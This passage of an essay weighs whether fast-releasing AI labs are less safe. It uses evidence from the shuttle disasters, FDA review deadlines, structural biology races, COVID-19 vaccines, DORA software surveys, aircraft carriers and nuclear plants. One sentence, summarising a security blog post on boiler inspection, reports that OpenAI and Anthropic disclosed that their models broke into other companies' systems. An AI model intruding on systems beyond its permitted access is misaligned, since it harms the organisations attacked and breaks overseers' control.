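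The Columbia board, which Vaughan advised, found the same pattern with the foam. Foam had come off in at least 65 of the 79 shuttle missions that had pictures good enough to check. NASA's rules didn't allow debris to hit the shuttle, but engineers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, looked again at the case for flying after the October strike, which was essentially that no foam had yet done dangerous damage. She wrote in an email that this reasoning "was lousy then and still is". So normalisation can continue even after a senior manager has noticed that the argument behind it is bad.

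### The trouble with accident inquiries

These cases are limited as evidence because investigators study organisations that have had a disaster and look hardest for whatever might have caused it. Suppose 90% of launches take place under schedule pressure and the pressure is harmless. About 90% of accident inquiries will still find schedule pressure. Knowing whether it is dangerous requires checking how common it was before launches that went well, which accident boards rarely do.

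Foam came off in at least 82% of the missions with usable pictures, and it destroyed one shuttle. Anyone who knew only about Columbia would greatly overestimate how often a foam strike is fatal. The board could correct for this because cameras had also recorded the successful flights, but there was no comparable record of how hurried managers had been before each flight.

Besides counting cases, investigators can trace a particular decision through memos and meetings, as the Columbia board did with the postponed foam analysis. This can show that pressure had an effect in one case, even if it doesn't show how often that happens. Vaughan went further than most by reconstructing the decisions about the O-rings from 1981 onwards. Nearly all of them preceded a successful flight, so she wasn't just inferring guilt from the explosion.

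The other reply is that a long run of hurried successes proves very little. Suppose hurrying doubles the chance of an accident from 1% to 2%. Then 98 out of 100 hurried launches will still go well, and the people involved will conclude that their critics were too worried. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubled risk at the 5% significance level, we would need about 2,300 hurried launches and 2,300 unhurried ones. The space shuttle flew only 135 times in thirty years, and frontier labs won't have enough releases to measure the risk of catastrophic failure either. Drug review offers larger numbers, since regulators have approved many products both close to deadlines and well away from them.

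### From pressure back to pace

Even if pressure does as much damage as critics suspect, pace is a poor way to detect it. The shuttle flew nine times in 1985, the year before the Challenger accident, when NASA was trying to raise its flight rate. It flew only five times in 2002, the year before the Columbia accident. An observer who judged NASA's safety by its flight rate would have been right to worry before Challenger but badly wrong to relax before Columbia. Columbia's last mission also launched about two years late after repeated postponements. Boeing took more than five years to get from its decision on the 737 MAX to certification.

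Comparing AI labs by pace is also problematic if they all face the same rivals, because the pressure would lower standards at the slow labs too. Some labs may be slow because they are behind, and if the race model is right, they have more reason to take risks than the leader does. The critics' argument supports a conclusion about particular labs only if the fast ones are also the ones that can't delay their releases. That might be true of some, but a lab that releases a model every month, and delays a release whenever testing reveals a serious problem, is under less schedule pressure than one that has promised investors a single launch by the end of the year.

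## What deadlines do to safety in drug review and science

Doctors keep reporting a drug's side effects for years after it reaches the market, so researchers can compare the safety of hurried and unhurried approvals. They can also separate how long a review took from how close to its deadline it finished, which critics of fast AI labs tend to treat as the same thing.

### Approvals just before the deadline

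Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no time limit on reviewing a new drug. A law passed that year let it charge drug companies fees to fund more reviewers, and in return set a deadline for each review. The FDA had six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months (ten from 1997) for most others. It had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

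Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that drugs approved just before these deadlines later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed the finding. Carpenter then studied the question again with new co-authors and a longer sample.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that the review deadline had clearly changed when the agency made its decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the law set the deadline, the rate had been lower in the sixth month than in either the fourth or the eighth.

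They then took 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others. The near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had about 70% more safety alerts. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise; the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 32.

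Difficult drugs take longer to review, which could explain why drugs approved close to the deadline had more problems. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience, but such adjustments can't catch everything. Their timing data weaken this explanation. Under the ten-month clock, they recorded no approvals of standard drugs in months eight and nine, so most of the standard drugs in the comparison group had probably missed the deadline. If difficulty alone explained the problems, those late drugs should have had the most.

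Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when FDA staff settle the dosage instructions and warnings on the label. In a 2003 survey by a government inspector general, staff complained of having to rush this step. The FDA also consulted its outside advisory committees less often once it had deadlines. So hurried reviewers may mostly have approved acceptable drugs with poor instructions. That would be less alarming than approving bad drugs, and a later warning can partly repair it.

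FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the 2012 dataset contained "several clear errors" and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected the data and added those variables, the link was no longer robust or statistically significant. A 2017 study from the same group, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, by Schick, Miller and colleagues, looked at more than 200 drugs submitted since late 1997. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation, closeness to the deadline predicted neither boxed warnings nor withdrawals.

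The economists' data corrections may be right even though they were defending their own agency. A more serious problem is that the sample included only 11 withdrawals. If approval near a deadline doubled the risk and half the drugs were approved in that window, we would expect about seven withdrawals in that group and four in the other, a gap that chance often produces. After this exchange, the sevenfold increase in Carpenter's paper is hard to believe, but a much smaller increase is still plausible.

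### Quick reviews had fewer problems

Downing, Shah and colleagues measured both closeness to the deadline and length of review in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), which covers the 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near the deadline had later safety events at 1.90 times the rate of other drugs (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had them at 0.46 times the rate of drugs with longer reviews (0.24 to 0.87).

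HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* reported 123 safety events among the drugs over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Only three were withdrawals, and the rest were new boxed warnings and official safety communications. The study therefore provides much more evidence about warnings than about drugs that should never have reached patients.

Short reviews of these drugs weren't a sign of carelessness. They were most likely short because a clean application gives reviewers little to argue about. If so, the reviews were fast partly because the drugs were safe, and requiring every review to finish within 200 days would probably increase the number of safety events rather than halve it, because reviewers would have less time for difficult drugs.

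The two categories overlap, because a priority drug approved on its 180th day has had a short review that also ran close to its deadline. If the two effects multiply, such a drug has 1.90 × 0.46 ≈ 0.87 times the event rate of one with a longer review that finished well before the deadline, so the effects roughly cancel out. The team urged caution in interpreting these associations, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics* (2017). Another reason for caution is that Schick and Miller found more serious events among priority-review drugs, which have the shorter deadline. A short deadline that the agency assigns in advance to a novel drug may relate to safety differently from a review that happens to go quickly.

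Downing and colleagues also found something close to the missing-checks explanation. Under "accelerated approval", the FDA accepts an early sign of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, and the company confirms the benefit later. These drugs had 2.20 times the rate of safety events of other drugs. Accelerated approval changes what the company must prove before the drug goes on sale, so this finding is about deferred evidence, not fast review. A more recent paper, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs later needed some safety action. But it has no comparison group, and most of the actions were ordinary new warnings, which Downing's team didn't count.

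The FDA's overall median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after another law in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. One of those colleagues, Clark Nardinelli, also worked on both replies to Carpenter. Staff numbers at the FDA's drug centre more than doubled between 1981 and 2005, so at least some of the speed came from extra staff. That is consistent with a deadline effect, because extra reviewers can shorten every review while the last weeks before a deadline remain a bad time to make a decision.

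### Deadlines that nobody imposed

All these studies share a weakness, which is that a drug's own problems may determine when its review ends. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) partly got around this by using dates unrelated to any particular drug. They collected approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea going back to 1980, and found that almost 19% came in December, more than double the share of an average month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West.

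Regulators had no quota to fill by the end of December, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break, and that approvals are easier to show as output than rejections.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than other drugs approved for the same kind of disease in the same year. The estimates for the United States and Europe are similar, though the American estimate alone falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. December drugs did even worse in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in that month.

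Cohen and colleagues checked whether drugs approved in December were unusual to begin with. The drugs were no more novel than others, and companies didn't seem to time their applications to reach tired reviewers at Christmas. American drugs that the FDA approved in December had more harmful effects than the rest, but drugs whose reviews were due to end in December, based on their application dates, did not.

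The data on harm are weaker than the data on approval dates. The reports, which come from doctors, patients and manufacturers, miss many cases, and a popular drug attracts more of them because more people take it. Adjusting the American figures for market size didn't change the result, but nobody had a count of how many patients took each drug without trouble. Cohen and colleagues also estimate 1,400 to 9,000 additional deaths a year. That estimate assumes that all the excess reports reflect harm that a less rushed review would have prevented. They say they can't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner.

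Even so, this is the best evidence in drug review that schedule pressure does damage by itself. It fits slightly awkwardly with the argument about AI labs, which starts from competition. These reviewers had no rival and no penalty to fear, yet an arbitrary deadline seems to have been enough to cause the damage.

### Scientists racing to publish

Competition makes structural biologists hurry. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which assigns each one objective measures of quality.

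*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models a scientist deciding how long to keep improving a project before publishing. More time raises the quality but also the risk that somebody else publishes first. Promising projects attract more teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst. In the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, proteins that looked more promising beforehand did draw more competitors, and teams finished those structures faster and at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that bringing the poor structures added since the archive opened in 1971 up to standard would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

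Hill and Stein found that the link between a protein's promise and hurried, inferior work was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. This comparison is the main reason to blame the incentive to publish first rather than the difficulty of important proteins. If difficulty were the cause, teams should also have needed more time for those proteins, but they took less.

The penalty for losing one of these races is surprisingly small. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish it at all. Quality still suffered among structural biologists, even though their stakes were milder than in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the winner takes everything.

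Hill and Stein also compared projects and found that the most rushed work was on the ones everybody wanted. An AI lab might likewise take proper care over most of its launches but rush the one capability that all its rivals are about to release, and its average pace wouldn't reveal that.

Speed was a bad sign in structural biology, where fear of a rival shortened the work on popular proteins, but a good sign in the FDA's shortest reviews, which were probably short because the applications were easy. The cause of the speed made the difference, and someone who sees only the elapsed time can't identify that cause.

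### The first COVID-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 were developed faster than anything in these datasets. Scientists published the virus's genome in January, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years.

COVID-19 vaccine developers saved time mainly by overlapping steps they would normally take in sequence. Moderna injected its first volunteers on 16 March 2020, while animal studies were still under way. Pfizer ran its trial phases as one continuous study. Factories made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, because governments had paid for them or promised to buy them. Companies don't usually do this, since they would have to discard the doses if the trial failed. Developers could also build on years of research on mRNA and related coronaviruses.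 Widespread infection sped up the trials too, because a trial can't measure protection until enough participants catch the disease.

The Covid-19 vaccine developers still ran large trials. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, with half of each group randomly assigned to a placebo. MDedge, a medical news service, noted in its report on the Downing study that most of the trials on which the FDA bases its approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients. Trials could still be paused, as AstraZeneca's American trial was for more than six weeks after a participant in Britain fell seriously ill.

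The programme also faced a lot of schedule pressure. The FDA wanted at least half the participants to be followed for two months after their last dose, which ruled out authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November. It published the requirement despite White House objections. Although the programme moved very fast, the regulator refused to accept less evidence to meet someone else's deadline.

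The FDA did leave some of the evidence for later. The vaccines first went into use after only two months of follow-up, when nobody knew how long protection would last. The agency waited for about six months of follow-up before it gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval in August 2021.

Later monitoring found side effects. The best known is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, which occurred mostly in young men after a second dose. For boys of 16 and 17 who had Pfizer's vaccine, American doctors reported roughly one case per 10,000 second doses. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine caused a sometimes fatal clotting disorder in a few people per million, and the FDA restricted its use in 2022.

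A slower programme with the same trials would very likely have missed these side effects too. If a trial gives a vaccine to *n* people and none of them has a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3/*n*. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial, which puts that limit at about 1 in 7,300. Both side effects usually appear within weeks of a dose, so watching the same volunteers for another year would hardly have helped. Finding them required many more people, through either a far larger trial or good monitoring after release.

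### Parallel work and omitted work

Suppose a lab plans three safety studies that take four, six and eight weeks. Running them one after another takes 18 weeks, while running them at the same time takes eight. A lab that skips the longest study and runs the other two in sequence takes ten weeks. A critic who judged these last two labs by speed alone would wrongly fault the faster one, which completed all three studies.

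Parallel work costs money, because the lab needs more staff and computers at once and may waste some of the effort. It can also make the work less safe. A team that does the steps in sequence can cancel the later ones if an early one goes badly, but Moderna's first volunteers received their injections before all the animal results were in. When a bad result does arrive, the organisation has to be willing to throw away what it has already paid for. A vaccine maker that has already filled a warehouse with doses has a strong motive to see a borderline result as a pass, which is one reason it shouldn't judge its own results.

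Some work that seems to run in parallel with a launch is really omitted. If outside testers are still working on launch day, the lab can truthfully say that it commissioned the test, but the result can't affect the decision to launch. A test runs in parallel only if its findings arrive before the step that is hard to reverse, and someone could still stop that step because of them. By this standard, making doses early was parallel work, since the doses stayed in storage until the FDA had decided. The long-term follow-up was deferred, which the FDA openly acknowledged and judged to be justified by the pandemic.

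### From drugs to AI models

The deadline studies probably apply to AI labs in one respect. Civil servants who earned nothing from an approval seem to have made somewhat worse decisions when a deadline was close, although the evidence is contested. Employees who own shares in the company and have a rival about to launch would probably be at least as affected. Carpenter's suspicion about labels also suggests examining whatever a lab leaves until last, which may well be the safeguards, since staff can't finish adjusting them until they know what the model can do.

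Drug review differs from an AI release, however, because a drug company can't approve its own drug. The FDA has traditionally demanded at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains, though its faster routes often accept fewer and shorter ones. An AI lab mostly chooses its own tests, decides what counts as passing, and can rewrite the policy that sets those standards. Pressure at a lab can therefore lower the standard for the next model as well as rush the current one. Pressure on an FDA reviewer can bring a decision forward or weaken a label, but it can't easily lower the standard for the next drug.

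The FDA's deadlines are also public, so Carpenter and Downing could measure how close to them drugs were approved. A lab's real deadline may come from a private promise to investors or a rumour about a competitor, so outsiders would need internal records to repeat these comparisons.

Parallel testing carries over least well to AI, because developers often keep changing a model while testers evaluate it. Vaccine makers settled on a formula before their large trials began, so the doses they stockpiled early contained the same vaccine that the volunteers received. A lab that overlaps testing with post-training saves time without weakening its testing only if it repeats, on the final version, every test whose result the later training could have changed.

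## The argument that fast organisations are also the safe ones

Many software companies repeat every test on the final version dozens of times a day, which is practical because computers run the tests. Monzo, a British bank, changes its live software more than 100 times a day. An engineer needs one colleague to review a change and can then release it with a single command. Price reports in *Safe at Any Speed* that Monzo's engineering team grew from about 50 people to more than 250 between mid-2018 and early 2020. Over that period, each engineer released more often and the bank had fewer incidents.

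People who favour the shared-cause explanation think Monzo was fast and safe for the same reasons. When releasing is easy, engineers release each small change as soon as it is ready. A reviewer can understand a small change completely, and if it breaks something, the engineers know where to look and can quickly reverse it. When releasing is slow and painful, engineers save up changes and release them together, so a fault could be in any of them. Automated tests catch many faults without making anyone wait. Clear authority also helps, because the team that knows the code can decide when to release it without convening a committee.

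Price overstates how much the arithmetic explains when he writes that this mechanism "rests on arithmetic rather than organisational culture". Suppose one change in 100 contains a fault. A team that releases 100 changes together has a 63% chance of a faulty release, while a team that releases them one at a time has a 1% chance each time. Both teams average one fault per 100 changes, so small releases lower the failure rate per release without improving the code. They do make the fault easier to find, but any reduction in the number of faults has to come from better review and testing.

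Better testing takes investment. Shopify, an online retail platform, cut its slow test runs from 45 minutes to 18 while making the tests more stable. The main reason to treat deployment capacity as evidence of discipline is that a team without good tests and quick repairs would soon spend all its time fixing things. But outsiders see a lab's release pace rather than its deployment capacity, and a careless lab can also release often for a while.

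### Brakes that allow speed

Some people go further and argue that safety measures make speed possible. *No Brakes, No Speed*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, makes this case using the history of steam boilers. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 workers. The state passed an inspection law in 1907, and engineers published a national boiler code in 1914. Once an independent inspector had to approve each boiler, factory owners could trust one they hadn't built. The post argues that AI customers have no such assurance. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems, so each customer now has to check AI agents for itself, which takes longer than a shared inspection would.

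The boiler history doesn't support the conclusion well. Steam already supplied most of the power in American factories before the Brockton explosion, so inspection can't have enabled its spread. The blogger also cites an insurer that began inspecting boilers in 1866. The boilers it insured failed much less often than others, but careful owners may have been more likely to buy the insurance. The point about AI customers is still plausible, but it concerns how fast a whole industry's products spread. A certificate could speed that up while delaying every launch.

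Drivers can also use better brakes to drive faster rather than more safely. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively, so they had about as many accidents as drivers without them. A lab with excellent monitoring might likewise release riskier models and end up no safer than a slower lab with worse monitoring.

### How DORA measures software teams

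The best-known evidence that speed and reliability go together comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018. It has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade, at first with Puppet, a company that sold automation software. Google and Puppet both had a commercial interest in the finding that automation is worthwhile.

DORA's classic measures are:

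- deployment frequency, or how often a team releases changes to users;
- lead time, or how long a finished piece of code takes to reach users;
- change failure rate, or the percentage of releases that cause a failure needing a quick fix or a reversal;
- recovery time, or how long the team takes to restore service after a failed release.

A change that the tests block before release doesn't count as a failure. Respondents answer for the main application they work on and choose from broad ranges. DORA's researchers then use cluster analysis, a statistical method that sorts similar answers into groups, without fixing the boundaries in advance. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) describes four groups:

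| Group | Share of respondents | Releases | Lead time | Change failure rate | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 19% | Several a day | Under a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | 22% | Daily to weekly | A day to a week | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | 35% | Weekly to monthly | A week to a month | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | 25% | Monthly to six-monthly | One to six months | 40% | A week to a month |

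Elite teams released 182 times as often as low performers and had one-eighth the failure rate. Earlier surveys found similar gaps. In Puppet and DORA's *2016 State of DevOps Report*, which surveyed about 4,600 people, the top group released 200 times as often as the bottom group and had a third of the failure rate. In 2019, the elite group's failure rate was a seventh of the low group's.

These figures are failures per release, which makes fast teams look better than failures per year would. An elite team that releases four times a day, or 1,460 times a year, has 73 failed releases a year at a 5% failure rate. A low performer that releases eight times a year at a 40% failure rate has about three. The elite team still causes much less disruption, because it repairs each failure within an hour, for a total of at most 73 hours. The low performer takes at least a week each time, so its failures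 last more than 500 hours in total. The elite team is safer only because it can undo its failures quickly. If each failure did permanent harm, the elite team would be far more dangerous, unless its failures were also much smaller.

The survey has other weaknesses. DORA recruits mostly through social media, email and word of mouth, supplemented by a paid panel, so people who care about these methods are more likely to answer. Respondents also report their own results, which can be inaccurate. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) cites an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19% but the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

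The grouping is also partly circular, because releasing often is part of what defines a high performer. An interviewer raised this objection in *Inside Look at State of DevOps Report Q&A with Puppet Labs*, and Puppet's representative, Brown, agreed that the measure was "a bit circular". The link between speed and reliability still means something, since the groups could have come out differently, with fast, unreliable teams in one and slow, reliable teams in another. But comparing only the best group with the worst exaggerates the link.

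### When the faster group failed more

The middle groups often break the pattern. In 2024 the high group released more often than the medium group, but its releases failed twice as often. DORA said it had chosen to call the faster teams "high performers" and the slower, more stable ones "medium performers". It also said more than half of the teams surveyed performed differently on speed than on stability.

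The 2016 survey probably had the same problem between its medium and low groups. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported failure rates of 0–15% for the high group and 31–45% for the medium group. If the high group's rate was 7.5%, the middle of its range, and the low group failed three times as often, the low group's rate was around 23%. The medium group would then have released more often than the low group and also failed more often.

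A year later, low performers had sped up but were failing more often and recovering more slowly. Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report* suggests that pressure to release faster had led them to neglect quality. This is the pressure explanation, although people usually cite this research against it. The finding suggests that teams become more reliable when they speed up because they have improved their tests, but less reliable when they speed up because someone told them to.

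The 2023 results are the strongest evidence against judging a team by its pace. According to DZone's *The 2023 DevOps Performance Clusters* (2023), the low and medium groups both released between once a week and once a month, with the same lead times. But the medium group's failure rate was 15% and the low group's was 64%, a difference an outsider couldn't have seen from release dates alone.

Price mentions the 2024 anomaly but still says that speed and reliability have gone together in every DORA report since 2014. That seems right for the top and bottom groups but not for the two in between. DORA has stopped using the four groups. According to RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, the 2025 report sorts teams into seven types, using measures such as burnout and product quality as well as speed and stability.

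DORA found that two of the seven types of team, with 40% of respondents between them, were both fast and stable, and concluded that the trade-off between speed and stability is a "myth". These teams show that nobody has to choose between the two, but not that slow teams are worse. Another 15% of respondents belonged to "stable and methodical" teams, which released slowly, made good products and had little burnout. Two other types, with 17% between them, were slow and unstable. In this survey, then, an observer could infer very little about a team's stability from its slowness, though fast teams were mostly stable.

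### Speed that comes from AI tools

The spread of AI coding tools tests the shared-cause explanation, because a tool can speed up a team without improving its discipline. In its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput (roughly, speed of delivery) and 7.2% more instability. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, 90% used AI at work. Those who relied on it more now reported higher throughput than similar people who relied on it less, but still more instability.

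Some developers argue that instability matters less if AI also helps to fix faults quickly. DORA tested this and found that instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

Google Cloud (2025) argues that a larger volume of changes leads to instability when a team lacks strong automated testing and fast feedback. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that speed improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability "kind of comes second". The survey's findings are correlations, and teams with unstable software may have turned to AI for help. Still, AI labs' own engineers use AI tools heavily, so some of a lab's recent pace may come from AI that writes its code, and that part isn't evidence of discipline.

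### Aircraft carriers

Software teams can usually tolerate failures that would be unacceptable in high-reliability organisations, such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied these organisations in the 1980s and described carrier flight operations at sea in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987).

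A carrier's crew may launch and land aircraft about a minute apart, on a short deck crowded with fuel, weapons and moving planes. Many of the crew are barely 20, and newcomers constantly replace them. Rochlin and his colleagues emphasised redundancy, which on a carrier means people as well as spare equipment. Several people follow each landing over separate channels and check one another. For instance, before a plane lands, more than one of them confirms that the cables that will stop it are set for its weight.

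Even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt flight operations if they see a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may review the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong. La Porte and Paula Consolini later described how, when the deck is busy, people with the relevant skill make decisions that their superiors would otherwise make.

So a high tempo doesn't rule out great care. But the carrier's methods differ from Monzo's. The bank became fast by removing sign-offs until one reviewer was enough, while the Navy pays many people to check things that somebody else has already checked. Anyone who says that a fast lab must have good processes should say which kind, because a lab that has cut its approvals to a minimum may be well prepared for a broken web page but badly prepared for a model that can help someone build a weapon.

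The carrier studies have the opposite problem to accident inquiries, because the Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records. Less reliable organisations may also have had redundancy and let junior staff stop the work. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, documents a series of close calls in the history of American nuclear weapons, behind an apparently excellent record. Sagan also warned that redundancy can cause accidents. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant flow, and some of the fuel melted.

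### Nuclear plants that ran harder for profit

The American nuclear industry offers a better comparison, because some plants came under new pressure to produce while others didn't. Starting in 1999, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. The new owners earned more for every extra hour a reactor ran. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that output rose about 10%, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down. Critics had feared that the new owners would skimp on safety.

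Catherine Hausman, another economist, tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at those they kept. This accounts for industry-wide improvements, but not for other differences between the two groups that emerged at the same time as the sales. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns and other events that could start an accident, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. She found no sign that safety had worsened. Most of her estimates pointed towards an improvement, though some were too imprecise to rule out no change.

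One likely reason is that the small failures she measured cost the new owners money. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that shuts down unexpectedly loses nearly $1 million in sales a day. A company that wants to run a reactor at full power all year has to maintain it well. The buyers also tended to own many reactors, so they could apply good practices from one reactor to the others.

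This is probably the best evidence outside software for the shared-cause explanation, but it can't show whether the worst accidents became more or less likely. Suppose each of 100 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year. If the new owners doubled that risk at every reactor, we would expect one extra meltdown per century. No study covering a decade or so could detect that. Hausman's measures are evidence about meltdowns only if the same habits prevent both small failures and large ones.

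The owners also couldn't relax the safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept inspectors at every plant and could order a reactor to shut down, whoever owned it. The study therefore shows that companies can pursue output without harming measured safety when a regulator sets and enforces the standard, but frontier labs mostly set their own standards.

### From software and reactors to AI models

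Part of a frontier lab works like an ordinary software company, and DORA's findings apply to that part fairly well. A lab that releases thirty products and features in a month with few outages probably has good automated tests and a reliable way of reversing mistakes. Olson's admiration for Anthropic's productivity is reasonable as a judgement about its engineering.

A lab that is good at releasing software may not test its models properly for dangerous capabilities, since different people do that work with different methods. Labs good at one would tend to be good at the other if the same managers hired, funded and listened to both groups equally well. That's plausible, but no study of software teams has measured it.

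A new model also lacks the features that make small releases safe. Training changes billions of the model's numbers at once, and no reviewer can read them to see what is different. A lab can limit who gets the model, but it can't release a tenth of the model's abilities at a time. If something goes wrong, the lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose files people have downloaded. It also can't undo harm that someone has done with the model's help.

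Quick recovery also depends on noticing the failure. When a bank's payments stop working, customers complain within minutes. If a model gives dangerous help to one user among millions, the lab may never find out, and its recorded failure rate will then be too low.

Carriers and reactors repeat the same work more often than AI labs do. A carrier's crew lands the same few types of aircraft thousands of times, and reactor operators train in simulators for faults that engineers have studied for decades. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues criticised high-reliability research partly because the organisations that researchers praised already understood their technology well. A frontier lab's newest model may do things that no earlier model could, so the lab's staff can't have practised dealing with them.

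### Habits that take years

High-reliability habits also take a long time to build. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and 39 in 1996. This was partly because they flew less, but the rate of serious accidents per flying hour also fell roughly twentyfold over those four decades. Better ships and aircraft contributed, as did training and standard procedures. Genesis Health System, which runs hospitals in Iowa, set out to copy high-reliability organisations and reported a large fall in serious safety events over about eight years, though it didn't explain clearly how it counted them. In October 2026, less than eight years had passed since OpenAI released GPT-2.

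Safety rules are harder to maintain when the work changes quickly. People learn to take a rule seriously when they see what it prevents. If the model, the tests and the safeguards all change every few months, staff may see the rules as outdated paperwork and find ways around them. Managers also have to rewrite the rules often, and each time they could weaken an inconvenient one.

Aircraft carriers stay reliable even though much of the crew is always new, so a lab with high staff turnover, or one that triples its workforce in a year, isn't bound to become careless. But the Navy has a settled way of landing aircraft to teach newcomers, and it trains each crew for months before sending the ship out. A lab would have to settle on its own practices, and then delay useful work while new staff learned them.

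Chip makers may be a closer parallel than carriers, because they design something new each time and can't easily fix it after manufacture. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to make rare errors in division, and replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. Chip companies commonly employ at least as many engineers to look for design faults as to create the design, and they still release new chips regularly. This suggests that an AI lab could release models often and still test them rigorously if it hired enough testers. But chip testers know what result a division should give, while AI testers have no complete specification of how a model should behave, so even a large, well-funded team can't be sure when it has finished.

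## The argument that frequent release teaches a lab to be safe

If testers can never be sure they have finished, a lab may learn more by releasing a model and watching what people do with it. This is the idea behind OpenAI's iterative deployment, which the company has defended in several documents since 2023.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that no amount of testing can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. So the company releases each system to a steadily growing group of users, and it runs its most capable models on its own services, where it can watch for misuse. It also wants society to have time to adjust. The post doesn't argue for speed itself, though. OpenAI had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, and it said later models might need longer.

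In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI goes further and argues that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" if AI improves steadily. OpenAI writes that it used to expect human-level AI to arrive in a single jump. On that view, the only way to practise for the jump was to treat weak models with far more caution than they seemed to need, which OpenAI says is why it first held back GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects steady progress, in which it learns from each model how to make the next one safe.

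Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who regrets spreading the phrase, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, which already looks much like iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the post subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, the post undermines its own method, because a lab that learns from experience has to act on early and ambiguous signs.

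Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related worry in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so holding it back made OpenAI look silly. He warned against concluding that the decision was stupid without understanding exactly why it was a mistake. A lab can conclude from a harmless outcome that caution is unnecessary, when the outcome shows only that this model was weak.

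OpenAI accepts that this approach has limits. The 2025 document describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had developed.

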